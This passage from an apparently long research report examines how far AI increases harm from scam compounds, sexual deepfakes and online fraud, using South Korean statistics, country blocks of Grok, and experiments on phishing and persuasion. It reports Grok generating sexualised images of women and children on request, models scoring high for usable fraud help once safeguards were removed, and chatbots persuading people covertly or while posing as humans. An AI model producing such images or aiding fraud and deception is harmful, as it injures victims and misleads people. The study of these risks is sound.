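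| Extends workers' reach to new languages | Compounds can stay where they are | Losses spread to people whose languages the workers cannot write |
| Makes operations easier to move | Fraud groups appear in new host countries | Losses may hardly change |

There is little sign so far that AI is replacing workers in scam centres. In July 2026, the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into these centres. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an October 2026 job advert for a "model" in Pakistan, offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a shift from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., which was noon to midnight in New York. According to an analyst who has studied thousands of such adverts, they seek people to appear in video calls for romance scams. Scammers would not need to pay real people this much if deepfakes worked well enough in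 these calls.

AI can replace some labour even while the workforce grows. If the number of victims tripled while AI halved the work needed for each one, a compound would need 50 per cent more workers. Coercion keeps labour cheap, which weakens the incentive to automate. If AI eventually replaced most of the workers, gangs would have less need for guarded sites and friendly officials. They could work from ordinary flats almost anywhere, including the victims' own countries.

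There is better evidence that AI extends workers' reach. The Cambodian group translated its fake investment chat from Chinese for American readers, and C4ADS argues that managers can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak. Yet recruiters still advertise for educated English speakers, perhaps because translated text is not enough for phone and video calls, or because the adverts describe attractive jobs that do not exist.

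If AI is helping scam compounds work in new languages, losses to long-running investment and romance scams should grow faster in countries where few compound workers write the local language than in English-speaking countries. Lu and Butler's data can't be used to test this because it includes only messages in English. In that data, scams that depend on a conversation roughly doubled each year, while those that depend on a link grew by 57 per cent a year. A growing role for AI could explain the faster growth of conversational scams, but so could a larger workforce or more people posting such conversations on Reddit.

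Operations are moving, though police pressure explains much of the movement. Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 and announced in August 2026 that no compounds remained. Le reports that the industry is regrouping in countries including Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. Gangs could also move long distances by taking their workers with them. Fortune reports that a rescue in Peru in late 2023 freed more than 40 Malaysians whom a Taiwan-based gang had trafficked there to commit online fraud.

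AI could make such moves easier by letting a gang restart with fewer people or recruit whoever is available locally. Researchers could test this by comparing groups that faced the same raids to see whether those that relied more on AI rebuilt faster. They would also need to track victims' losses. If Cambodia's compounds closed but Americans and Australians kept losing as much money to the same groups, the crackdown would have moved the offenders without reducing the harm.

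## Do national laws change how much sexual deepfake abuse occurs?

Sexual deepfake abuse means using AI to make or share a sexual image of a real person without their consent. It depends on few of the conditions that shape international fraud. The offender usually takes no money from the victim, so payment rules do little to prevent it, and a picture needs no translation. Offender and victim often know each other, and when they do, one country's law can usually apply to both. AI also supplies most of the skill, since people who could never have made a convincing fake by hand can get one from an app. Uplift therefore probably accounts for a much larger share of this harm than of the phishing aimed at Japan.

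Almost anyone with photographs online can become a victim. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined requests for sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite its finding that 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Those studies may have covered different sites, so the true shift could be smaller. 서울신문's article on deepfake threats in South Korea, *“다시 만나자” 딥페이크 유포·협박… 가해자 43% ‘전 연인’* (2026), reports that 42.5 per cent of female victims named a former partner as the offender.

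### What surveys in several countries found

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery*. Of these, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, an average of only about 35 people per country, and 1.8 per cent admitted to some form of offending. People in countries with specific laws still reported both abuse and offending, which Umbach and colleagues took as a sign that such laws do not deter enough. But some abuse could persist even if a law deterred many people, just as burglary persists where it is punished. To judge a law, we need to know how common the abuse was before it, or how common it is in a similar country without one.

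*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) compares deepfakes with other abuse involving intimate images across several countries. Threats to share an image were the most common experience, and digitally altered images were the least common. The paper advises caution in comparing its rates with earlier ones because studies differ in their definitions and the period they ask about. It also notes that victims may not know an image exists. This is a bigger problem for measuring image-based abuse than for measuring fraud, because fraud victims usually notice the missing money eventually.

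The newest figures come from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), which draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 in 25 said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF writes that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" this, but that number is a projection from national rates and population data. The surveys reached only about 11,000 children.

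A rate of 1 in 25 means 40 victims in a sample of 1,000 children. Another country with 30 victims in a sample of the same size could easily have the same true rate. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 3 per cent after a new law, a government would need to survey about 5,300 children before the law and as many again afterwards.

The ten-country survey and UNICEF's cannot be combined to show a trend because they sampled different age groups and UNICEF asked only about the past year. Neither survey covered the same countries before and after a change in the law.

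### South Korea before and after its 2024 law

South Korea tightened its law quickly and has since published several kinds of figures. The security company Security Hero had already named South Korea the country most targeted by deepfake pornography, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. South Korean singers and actresses made up more than half of the people shown in deepfake pornography worldwide, though the people who made it could live anywhere.

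The cases that led to the new law were more local. In August 2024, Telegram chat rooms were discovered where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. About 800 students reported intimate deepfakes of themselves to the authorities that year. At the time, the law covered only fakes made "for the purpose of dissemination", according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Police began a crackdown on 28 August. An amendment in October removed the need to prove intent to distribute and made possession and viewing punishable, according to Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* reports that offenders face up to three years in prison.

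The next table gives the police figures for each period as a daily rate. The figures come from police statistics for 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*, The Korea Times (2024) and Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025).

| Period | Deepfake sex crimes reported per day |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 |
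| January to late August 2024 | 1.9 |
| 7 to 13 September 2024 | 17.6 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4.3, or 5.0 with deepfakes of minors that police class as child exploitation material |

Reports rose too fast in September 2024 for the rise to be mainly due to more offending. News of the chat rooms probably led people to look for images of themselves, and some of what they found may have been months old. Reports then fell by 84 per cent in about six weeks, even though the law expanded in October.

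Reports had already risen from one every two days in 2023 to almost two a day in the first eight months of 2024. This earlier rise is better evidence that offending increased, because it came before the crackdown and the new law, so neither can explain it. Cheaper and better AI tools could explain it, but victims may also have become more willing to report.

Reports in the year to October 2025 were more than twice as frequent as before the scandal. The Korea Herald reported in November 2025 that police attributed the growth in arrests for online sex crimes partly to easier AI tools and partly to the wider law. The suspects' ages fit the legal explanation. Police arrested 573 deepfake suspects from January to November 2024, of whom 463 were teenagers, and about 1,440 in the year to October 2025, of whom 895 were teenagers. The number of teenage suspects roughly doubled, while the number of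 older suspects rose about fivefold. Punishing possession and viewing could have caused this difference, because it lets police arrest adults who viewed the images without making any.

Police also identified suspects more often. They solved 80 per cent of deepfake cases in the year to October 2025, compared with an arrest rate of 48 per cent in 2023. Better investigation may be only part of the reason, because when police find an illegal image on someone's phone, they usually already have a suspect.

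Some recorded cases may not involve AI. Moon describes four teenagers who told victims that fake sexual videos of them were circulating, then used the lie to pressure them into making real ones. Moon says South Korean police take a broad view of deepfake crime that includes this kind of deception and blackmail. Financial News defines it more narrowly, as only edited or synthesised material.

To distinguish a rise in offending from a rise in reporting or a broader legal definition, police would have to publish cases by the act involved, and researchers would have to measure what share of victims report. In a hypothetical example, recorded cases triple from 500 to 1,500 after a law is widened. If 600 of the later cases involve only possession or viewing, which the old law did not cover, 900 are comparable with the original 500. If victims reported a third of these incidents before the change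 and half afterwards, the true number rose from 1,500 to 1,800, an increase of 20 per cent, while the police count rose by 200 per cent.

### Did abuse fall after the crackdown?

South Korean records since then are inconsistent. *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (장, 2026) reports that police said in June 2026 that there had been fewer deepfake offences in the previous six months than a year earlier. Police credited the stricter law and the crackdown but did not say how large the decrease was. *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* (조, 2026) reports 419 arrests for deepfake offences from January to July 2026. That is about 60 a month, half the rate in the year to October 2025, but the total may include only cases in which police used detection software.

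The media regulator's figures moved in the opposite direction. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives 7,187 videos for 2023, 23,109 for 2024 and 15,808 for 2025. The regulator received 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026, 65 per cent more per month than in 2025.

Both records could be accurate. Police count offences, often after a victim has complained, whereas the regulator counts videos, and one video can reappear on many sites. The law could have deterred South Korean teenagers while sites abroad kept spreading old material and fakes of celebrities. Foreign platforms answered only 58 per cent of police requests for data, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026), and overseas sites rarely comply with the regulator's removal requests.

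South Korea's national support centre for victims provides a third record. South China Morning Post's *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI* reports that the centre's cases of manipulated images rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024. ZDNet Korea's *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (2026) reports that they rose again to 1,616 in 2025, but only 745 of those cases involved new victims, while the other 871 involved people already receiving help. If everyone the centre carried over into 2024 was among the 423 cases of 2023, it took on at least 961 new victims in 2024. In that case, the number of new victims fell by at least 22 per cent in 2025, although total cases rose by 17 per cent.

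This is some evidence that abuse of people in South Korea declined after its 2024 peak, but much weaker evidence that the amendment caused the decline. The scandal, the crackdown and the new law all came within about ten weeks, and a count that starts at the height of a scandal is likely to fall anyway. As with the claim that regulation reduced AI fraud in China, a fall in recorded cases is not enough to show that a law caused it.

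### Grok in January 2026

Many things changed at once in South Korea, but in January 2026 governments in many countries responded differently to the same product, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that a public tool allows "out of the box" from harm that requires specialist skill to adapt a model. A government can interrupt the first kind by blocking one service, but a block doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

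On 8 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Two days later, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The dates below also draw on *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) and *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (ContentAsia, 2026).

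| Country | Block began | Block ended |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Reportedly by 25 January |
| Malaysia | By 12 January | Between 21 and 25 January, after talks with X |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January |

Other governments and regulators in Europe and Asia condemned the images or opened inquiries without cutting off access. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the authorities would lift the three blocks once X and xAI complied with local law and added stronger safeguards.

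The blocks may therefore have worked mainly as bargaining tools. ContentAsia quotes Malaysian and Philippine officials who were satisfied with the new safeguards, but their statements include no count of abusive images before, during or after the blocks. Even if such images became rarer in Indonesia after 10 January, the subscription limit of 8 January could explain the drop. That limit applied everywhere, so countries that did nothing may have benefited from other countries' pressure on xAI.

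A block also stops only users inside the country, so people abroad can still target its residents. If most offenders know their victims, this gap matters less than it would for fraud, but it matters a great deal for celebrities.

Researchers could test the blocks' effect by comparing daily counts of abusive requests from accounts in the three countries with counts from neighbours that left Grok available. They would also have to check whether users switched to other tools or hid their location. X posts can provide some of the data, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) is an empirical study of abusive images on the platform. The blocks lasted between five days and about two weeks, so only a large effect would stand out from ordinary daily variation.

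### Making, sharing, supplying and hosting

Laws on sexual deepfakes target different acts, and each law changes a different part of the opportunity for abuse. Mai and colleagues compare the rules in England and Wales with those in the United States.

| Law aimed at | What it changes | Examples | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | The risk of punishment, even for an image kept private | South Korea, England and Wales | Police in South Korea report fewer offences but cannot separate the law from the crackdown |
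| Possessing or viewing | The audience | South Korea | More adult suspects; the effect on viewing is unknown |
| Sharing | The risk in spreading an image | England and Wales, United States | Activity rose on some sites after a vote on the US law |
| Supplying tools | Access to the facilitator | England and Wales, Minnesota | No prosecutions yet in England and Wales or the United States |
| Hosting | How long an image stays online | Britain, United States, South Korea | Sites outside a country's reach often ignore requests |

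The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to distribute intimate images of adults without their consent, including synthetic ones, but not to make or possess them. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. England and Wales ban creating the images as well as distributing them. A ban on creation matters most for offenders who never share the images, but their victims are unlikely to find out and complain, so police would usually discover the offence only while investigating something else.

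The best statistical test of these laws measures the sharing of deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines activity on sites that host such material around 28 April 2025, the day the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. It compares posts about deepfakes with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other activity chosen because it had followed a similar trend until then. On one site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose well above their control. The deviation was the largest of 51 such comparisons, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

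The study does not show that the law increased abuse. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for this material, closed about a week after the vote, and some of its users probably moved to the sites in the study. On a second site, the rise is still statistically significant when the paper dates the intervention to 16 March, so the test does not show that the vote caused that growth. The study is evidence that passing a bill and closing one large site did not quickly suppress the trade. It did not test the 48-hour removal duty, which took effect only in May 2026.

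Laws against tools come closest to targeting uplift. Minnesota forbids companies from letting users create fake nudes of identifiable people, but exempts services that require substantial skill from the user. The law therefore covers apps that replace that skill, but not the software a skilled editor could have used before AI. England and Wales ban generators made or supplied with the intention of producing abusive images. This ban leaves out general-purpose image editors, which people can also use for abuse.

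The number of substitutes limits the effect of any such ban. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70 per cent complied with requests for nude images. Closing one of the compliant services would leave more than 100 others that comply, so the uplift from any single service may be close to zero even if the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

A rule for the companies that host AI models could remove many tools at once. When Civitai, one such company, tightened its policy, the news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade. But *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) leaves the policy's effect on other tools to future research. That effect would be hard to trace because apps that undress people in photographs do not disclose which models they run.

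Hosting rules are more likely to reduce the harm from each image than the number of images people make. A fake that stays online for two days should reach fewer of the victim's classmates than one that stays up for a month. Police count one offence either way, so their figures would not show that benefit. Researchers would need to measure how long each image stayed online and how many people saw it.

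### Why an ordinary experiment cannot measure uplift here

In many fields, researchers could measure uplift by giving half of a group of volunteers an AI tool and the other half older software, then comparing their results. Mai and colleagues explain that such trials are difficult here because the material is illegal. A realistic trial would require volunteers to commit the offence, and every successful result would harm a real person.

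England and Wales have passed a defence that would let approved organisations test whether AI systems can produce illegal images, but it is not yet in force. The United States has no equivalent. These tests would not measure how many people would use a system against a classmate, or what those people would have done without it. Some would have done nothing, while others might have secretly filmed the victim or spread a real photograph.

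Researchers could use consenting adults or invented faces instead. Such experiments could show how much time and skill an app saves, but they would leave out what matters most in a real case, which is that the victim has not consented and the person using the app risks arrest or expulsion from school.

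## What do experiments on AI assistance show about harm in a particular country?

Experiments on fraud are easier to run than experiments on sexual deepfakes, because researchers can replace the theft with something harmless, such as a click on a link or a small donation. Research on AI-enabled fraud takes three forms. Model evaluations test what help a model will give someone who asks. Human trials compare how people respond to AI with how they respond to a person or an ordinary message. Risk models combine such results with estimates of how many offenders there are, how often they attack and how much each successful attack costs. All three mostly leave out local conditions, such as payment checks, that affect how much harm follows in a particular country.

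### What help do models give?

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, split each fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two requests for each stage. Some versions of the requests stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent one. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. The full test had 1,674 conversations of 12 requests each, for a total of 20,088 requests.

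Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each response for actionability and information access, both on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is a refusal. For actionability, a 2 is generic information and a 4 is material an offender could use immediately. For information access, a 2 is what a basic web search would find and a 4 is detailed guidance that includes how to fix problems.

| Share of responses | Actionability | Information access |
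|---|---|---|
| All models, score of 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, score of 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Models with safeguards removed, score of 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that these models add relatively little unless someone works extensively to get around their safeguards. But an average across fourteen models understates what an offender could get, because offenders can choose the most helpful model and ask it repeatedly. If each request to a model without safeguards had an independent 22.5 per cent chance of producing usable material, the chance of getting some from five requests would be 72 per cent.

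The scores also seem to measure models' willingness to help more than their ability. When the requests sounded innocent, a small version of Llama 3.1 without safeguards scored highest on actionability, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, scored lowest. The evaluation included no models from Google or Chinese developers. It also did not cover Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 or anything released since, so its finding of limited help applies to models from 2025 and earlier.

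The researchers did not measure uplift, because they had no comparison group attempting the same tasks without AI. They relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would have found. The test covered only text and focused on useful information, whereas scam compounds have used ChatGPT largely for translation.

### Does AI make phishing emails more successful?

The results of these experiments depend heavily on what researchers compare the AI with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent each of 101 people one of four types of email. The recipients were mostly students and others linked to American universities.

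| Email | Tailored to | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | A university audience | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers as a group | 54% |
| Written by AI | The individual | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | The individual | 56% |

AI added 42 percentage points compared with the adapted spam and nothing compared with the experts. The 42 points reflect personalisation as well as AI, because the AI tool had researched each person's work and interests. Each group had about 25 people, so the comparison with the experts could easily have missed a true gap of 20 points in either direction.

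AI may still have helped by lowering costs. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a new one for each person. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large audiences. An offender who could otherwise afford only generic emails might gain most of the 42 points, while one who already employs skilled writers would mainly save on wages.

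This trial is now mostly of historical interest because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same click rates, so it isn't evidence about newer models despite its later date.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, with 7,700 participants, for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They used people's email addresses to find public information about them and tested phishing emails that a language model had personalised. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), the participants were employees of a university in Braunschweig, Germany, and personalisation nearly tripled the success rate. The trial's size makes it much stronger evidence than the 2024 result, but it shows the value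 of personalisation, which a human could also have provided at greater cost.

Neither trial measured financial losses. BIFOLD, one of the research institutes behind the German trial, advises organisations to assume that phishing will compromise some accounts and to limit what an intruder can do next. A click on the same phishing link would cause more harm in an organisation without such limits.

### Can AI win trust and money in conversation?

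Romance and investment scams depend on long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI program. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers to install it, while the human partners persuaded 18 per cent.

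In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners had only six hours of training, so the AI's advantage over practised scammers could be smaller. People also agree much more readily to install a free app than to send their savings. Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said scam groups hand the conversation to senior specialists when it is time to extract money.

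In an experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants had a text chat and could then donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, some with professional fundraisers and some with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

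Claude was therefore more than three times as effective as the fundraisers, but this ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect was small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude would have been less than twice as effective if the fundraisers' true effect were at the top of that range, and 14 times as effective if it were at the bottom. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two effects is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

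In experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it was limited to messages of human length and speed. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. If the same is true of fraud, AI may help scammers more in countries where they use messaging apps than in countries where they telephone, because a 294-word reply is hard to take in over the phone.

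Neither Claude nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on donations when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. This matters more for a fraudster who needs repeated payments over several months than for one who gets the money immediately.

The participants had also agreed to paid conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that persuasion can be much weaker when it happens in the background. In this field experiment, a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the subject came up. The effect after eight weeks was small, while a single conversation in which an AI argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Unlike this chatbot, fraudsters can raise the subject of money themselves, but they still need strangers to keep replying.

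### Do the results apply in other countries?

None of these fraud trials can show whether AI works better in one country than in another. Gressel's 22 volunteers came from 12 countries, fewer than two per country on average. The American and German phishing trials used different emails and different kinds of participants, so comparing their click rates would not show which population is easier to deceive.

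The closest thing to a comparison between countries is a set of experiments on political persuasion before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In the United States, one chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and another moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

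The candidates and campaigns also differed between countries, so Canadians and Poles may not be easier to persuade. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in the United States, among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The topic may therefore matter as much as the country. All the participants also knew they were talking to an AI, a fact that a fraudster would usually hide.

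Research in other languages often tests software rather than people. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui generated phishing emails in Japanese but tested only whether detection programs could recognise them. The results are some evidence about Japan's defences, but they don't show how many Japanese readers the emails would deceive.

How well defences work can also vary by language. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 classified 97.2 per cent of emails correctly in English and 70.9 per cent in Bangla. Accuracy was lower in Bangla because the model flagged 31 per cent of legitimate emails as phishing, compared with 2 per cent in English. It still caught every phishing email in Bangla, but an organisation would probably switch off a filter that blocked almost a third of its legitimate mail. The published percentages fit a test with only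 nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones per language, so they are much better evidence about false alarms than about missed attacks.

### How does a risk model turn these results into harm?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated harm in dollars by multiplying four inputs:

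expected yearly harm = offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × damage per success

They measure uplift as ratios. Volume uplift shows how much AI increases the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts per offender × offenders, with AI) ÷ (attempts per offender × offenders, without AI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 offenders make 10 attempts each without AI, and 150 offenders make 20 attempts each with AI. Attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000, so volume uplift is 3. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for the same ratio applied to an attempt's chance of success. If AI also raised that chance from 1 to 2 per cent, efficacy uplift would be 2 and successful attacks would rise sixfold, from 10 to 60.

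Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets offenders attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula because it involves a change in who the victims are. Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large organisations. For ransomware, the estimated number of offenders attacking small companies grew with AI, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

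A ratio also fails when nobody attempted an attack before. If no foreign group had tried a certain fraud in Finnish and AI led to 500 attempts a year, calculating volume uplift would require dividing by zero, but the 500 extra attempts would still be meaningful.

In the model, the AI of late 2025 increases harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. However, the inputs are weak. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, and a language model playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in harm than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimates, even those for phishing, also depend on AI's performance in two hacking tests, and the model leaves out how defenders react to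 AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Which inputs depend on the country?

The model estimates worldwide harm, but all four inputs could differ from one country to another.

| Input | Local conditions that could change it |
|---|---|
| Offenders | How many can write the language or have a tool that does |
| Attempts per offender | Access to phone lines, messaging apps and contact details |
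| Chance of success | Payment checks, login security and spam filters |
| Damage per success | Victims' savings, transfer limits and how quickly banks recover money |

Averaging each input across countries can give a badly wrong total, because offenders do not spread their attempts evenly. If they make 900 attempts in a country where 1 per cent succeed and 100 in a country where 10 per cent succeed, they succeed 19 times. Multiplying all 1,000 attempts by the average of the two success rates, 5.5 per cent, would give 55. A model of national harm therefore needs each country's own inputs, and the experiments above supply at most one of them, the chance that a victim clicks or agrees.

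### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift is harm with AI divided by harm without it, and absolute uplift is the difference between the two. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about where AI matters most. In an invented example, fraudsters contact 10,000 people in each of two countries. Without AI, they persuade 100 people in each country to send $1,000 each, and with AI they persuade 200. Banks stop 90 per cent of these payments in country A and 10 per cent in country B.

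| | Country A (check stops 90%) | Country B (check stops 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen without AI | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Stolen with AI | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Relative uplift | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute uplift | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The check stops the same share of payments with and without AI, so it cancels out of the ratio. As with the cloned-voice calls, a persuasion trial would give the same result for both countries, even though AI adds nine times as much harm in country B.

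The result changes if AI also weakens the check, for instance by helping the fraudster prepare the victim for the bank's questions. If half of the payments the check would have stopped now get through, it stops 45 per cent of payments in country A and 5 per cent in country B.

| | Country A (check now stops 45%) | Country B (check now stops 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen without AI | $10,000 | $90,000 |
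| Stolen with AI | $110,000 | $190,000 |
| Relative uplift | 11 | 2.1 |
| Absolute uplift | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Relative uplift is now five times as large in country A, because its check had been preventing most of the losses. Absolute uplift is the same in both countries, although country A still loses less in total. If AI got more than half of the blocked payments through, it would add more harm in the country with the better check.

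Relative uplift is therefore better for comparing a tool's effects under different conditions, and absolute uplift is more useful for deciding where extra protection would prevent the most harm. Neither measure from a trial necessarily applies in other settings. In Gressel's experiment, the AI persuaded about 2.6 times as many people as the humans did, but AI could not produce the same ratio for scammers who already persuaded half of their targets, because that would require persuading more than 100% of them.

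Banks could measure the missing part themselves by asking volunteers to play customers coached by a fraudster. Some volunteers would tell a story written by a person and others one written by AI, and the bank would count how many payments its staff let through for each group. Running the same test in two countries would show whether AI weakens one country's checks more than the other's.

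## What does a rise in many countries at once prove?

Another way to look for uplift is to see whether recorded harm rises after a new AI tool becomes available almost everywhere. A bank dropping a payment check can explain a rise in one country, but probably not in thirty countries in the same month. Even a rise that widespread doesn't prove that the tool is responsible, because other things also reach many countries at once.

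### Extending the old trend

Researchers usually study such a change with an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the counts before an event, extend it past the event as the counterfactual, and compare it with the actual counts. Suppose a website for reporting scams receives 100, 110, 120 and 130 reports in the four months before a chatbot's release, then 190 and 200 in the two months after. The old trend would have given 140 and 150, so the estimated effect of the release is 50 extra reports a month. Comparing the averages before and after would give 80, because it would include growth that was already under way.

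The method assumes that nothing else changed the counts at that moment. If a popular newspaper printed the website's address in the week of the release, some or all of the 50 extra reports could come from its readers, and the calculation would give the same result. A longer record before the event gives a more reliable trend but doesn't help with this problem.

### Cybercrime reports after ChatGPT's release

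Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. For each one they estimated:

reports in a week = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × release + β₃ × time since release + error

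β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly growth before the release. The release variable is 0 before 30 November and 1 afterwards, so β₂ measures the immediate jump. β₃ is the change in weekly growth after the release.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Reports collected | 464,190,074 | 281,115 |
| Weekly growth before the release (β₁) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
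| Immediate jump (β₂) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in weekly growth (β₃) | −16,670, not statistically significant | +10.2 |

The jumps are large. Weekly reports rose by roughly 24 per cent on AbuseIPDB, from a fitted trend of about 4.6 million in late November 2022, and by roughly 76 per cent on Chainabuse, from about 950.

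The later decline on AbuseIPDB accumulates by 16,670 every week, so by the end of October 2023 it would have removed about 800,000 of the 1.12 million extra weekly reports. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because 16,670 is small beside 1.12 million. They suggest that it happened because people became more alert to AI scams and defences improved, but a temporary burst of reports unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

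The evidence for sustained growth on Chainabuse is weaker than it looks in the table. High weekly counts tend to follow one another, so a run of them provides less information than the same number of independent observations. When Luu and Samuel accounted for this and for the price of Bitcoin, the immediate jump was still statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the change in growth was not (p = 0.263).

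The Chainabuse figures are also inconsistent. A regression of this kind reproduces the total of the data it was fitted to. The AbuseIPDB coefficients imply about 470 million reports, close to the stated number, but the Chainabuse coefficients imply only about 163,000, below the stated number. The weekly analysis may have used only part of the Chainabuse data.

### What else changed in November 2022?

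FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Its collapse could have increased scam reports because customers who had lost money had a reason to complain, fraudsters could offer them fake help recovering it, and the news made other investors check their own accounts more closely. In weekly data, a jump that began with FTX's collapse would look almost the same as one that began with ChatGPT's release.

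Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin does not rule out this explanation. The price fell by about $5,000 in early November, and a fall of that size is associated with only about 33 more reports a week in Luu and Samuel's model. The model would not capture the effect of the anger and publicity that followed the collapse. Daily counts would be more useful, because ChatGPT cannot have caused any rise between 11 and 29 November.

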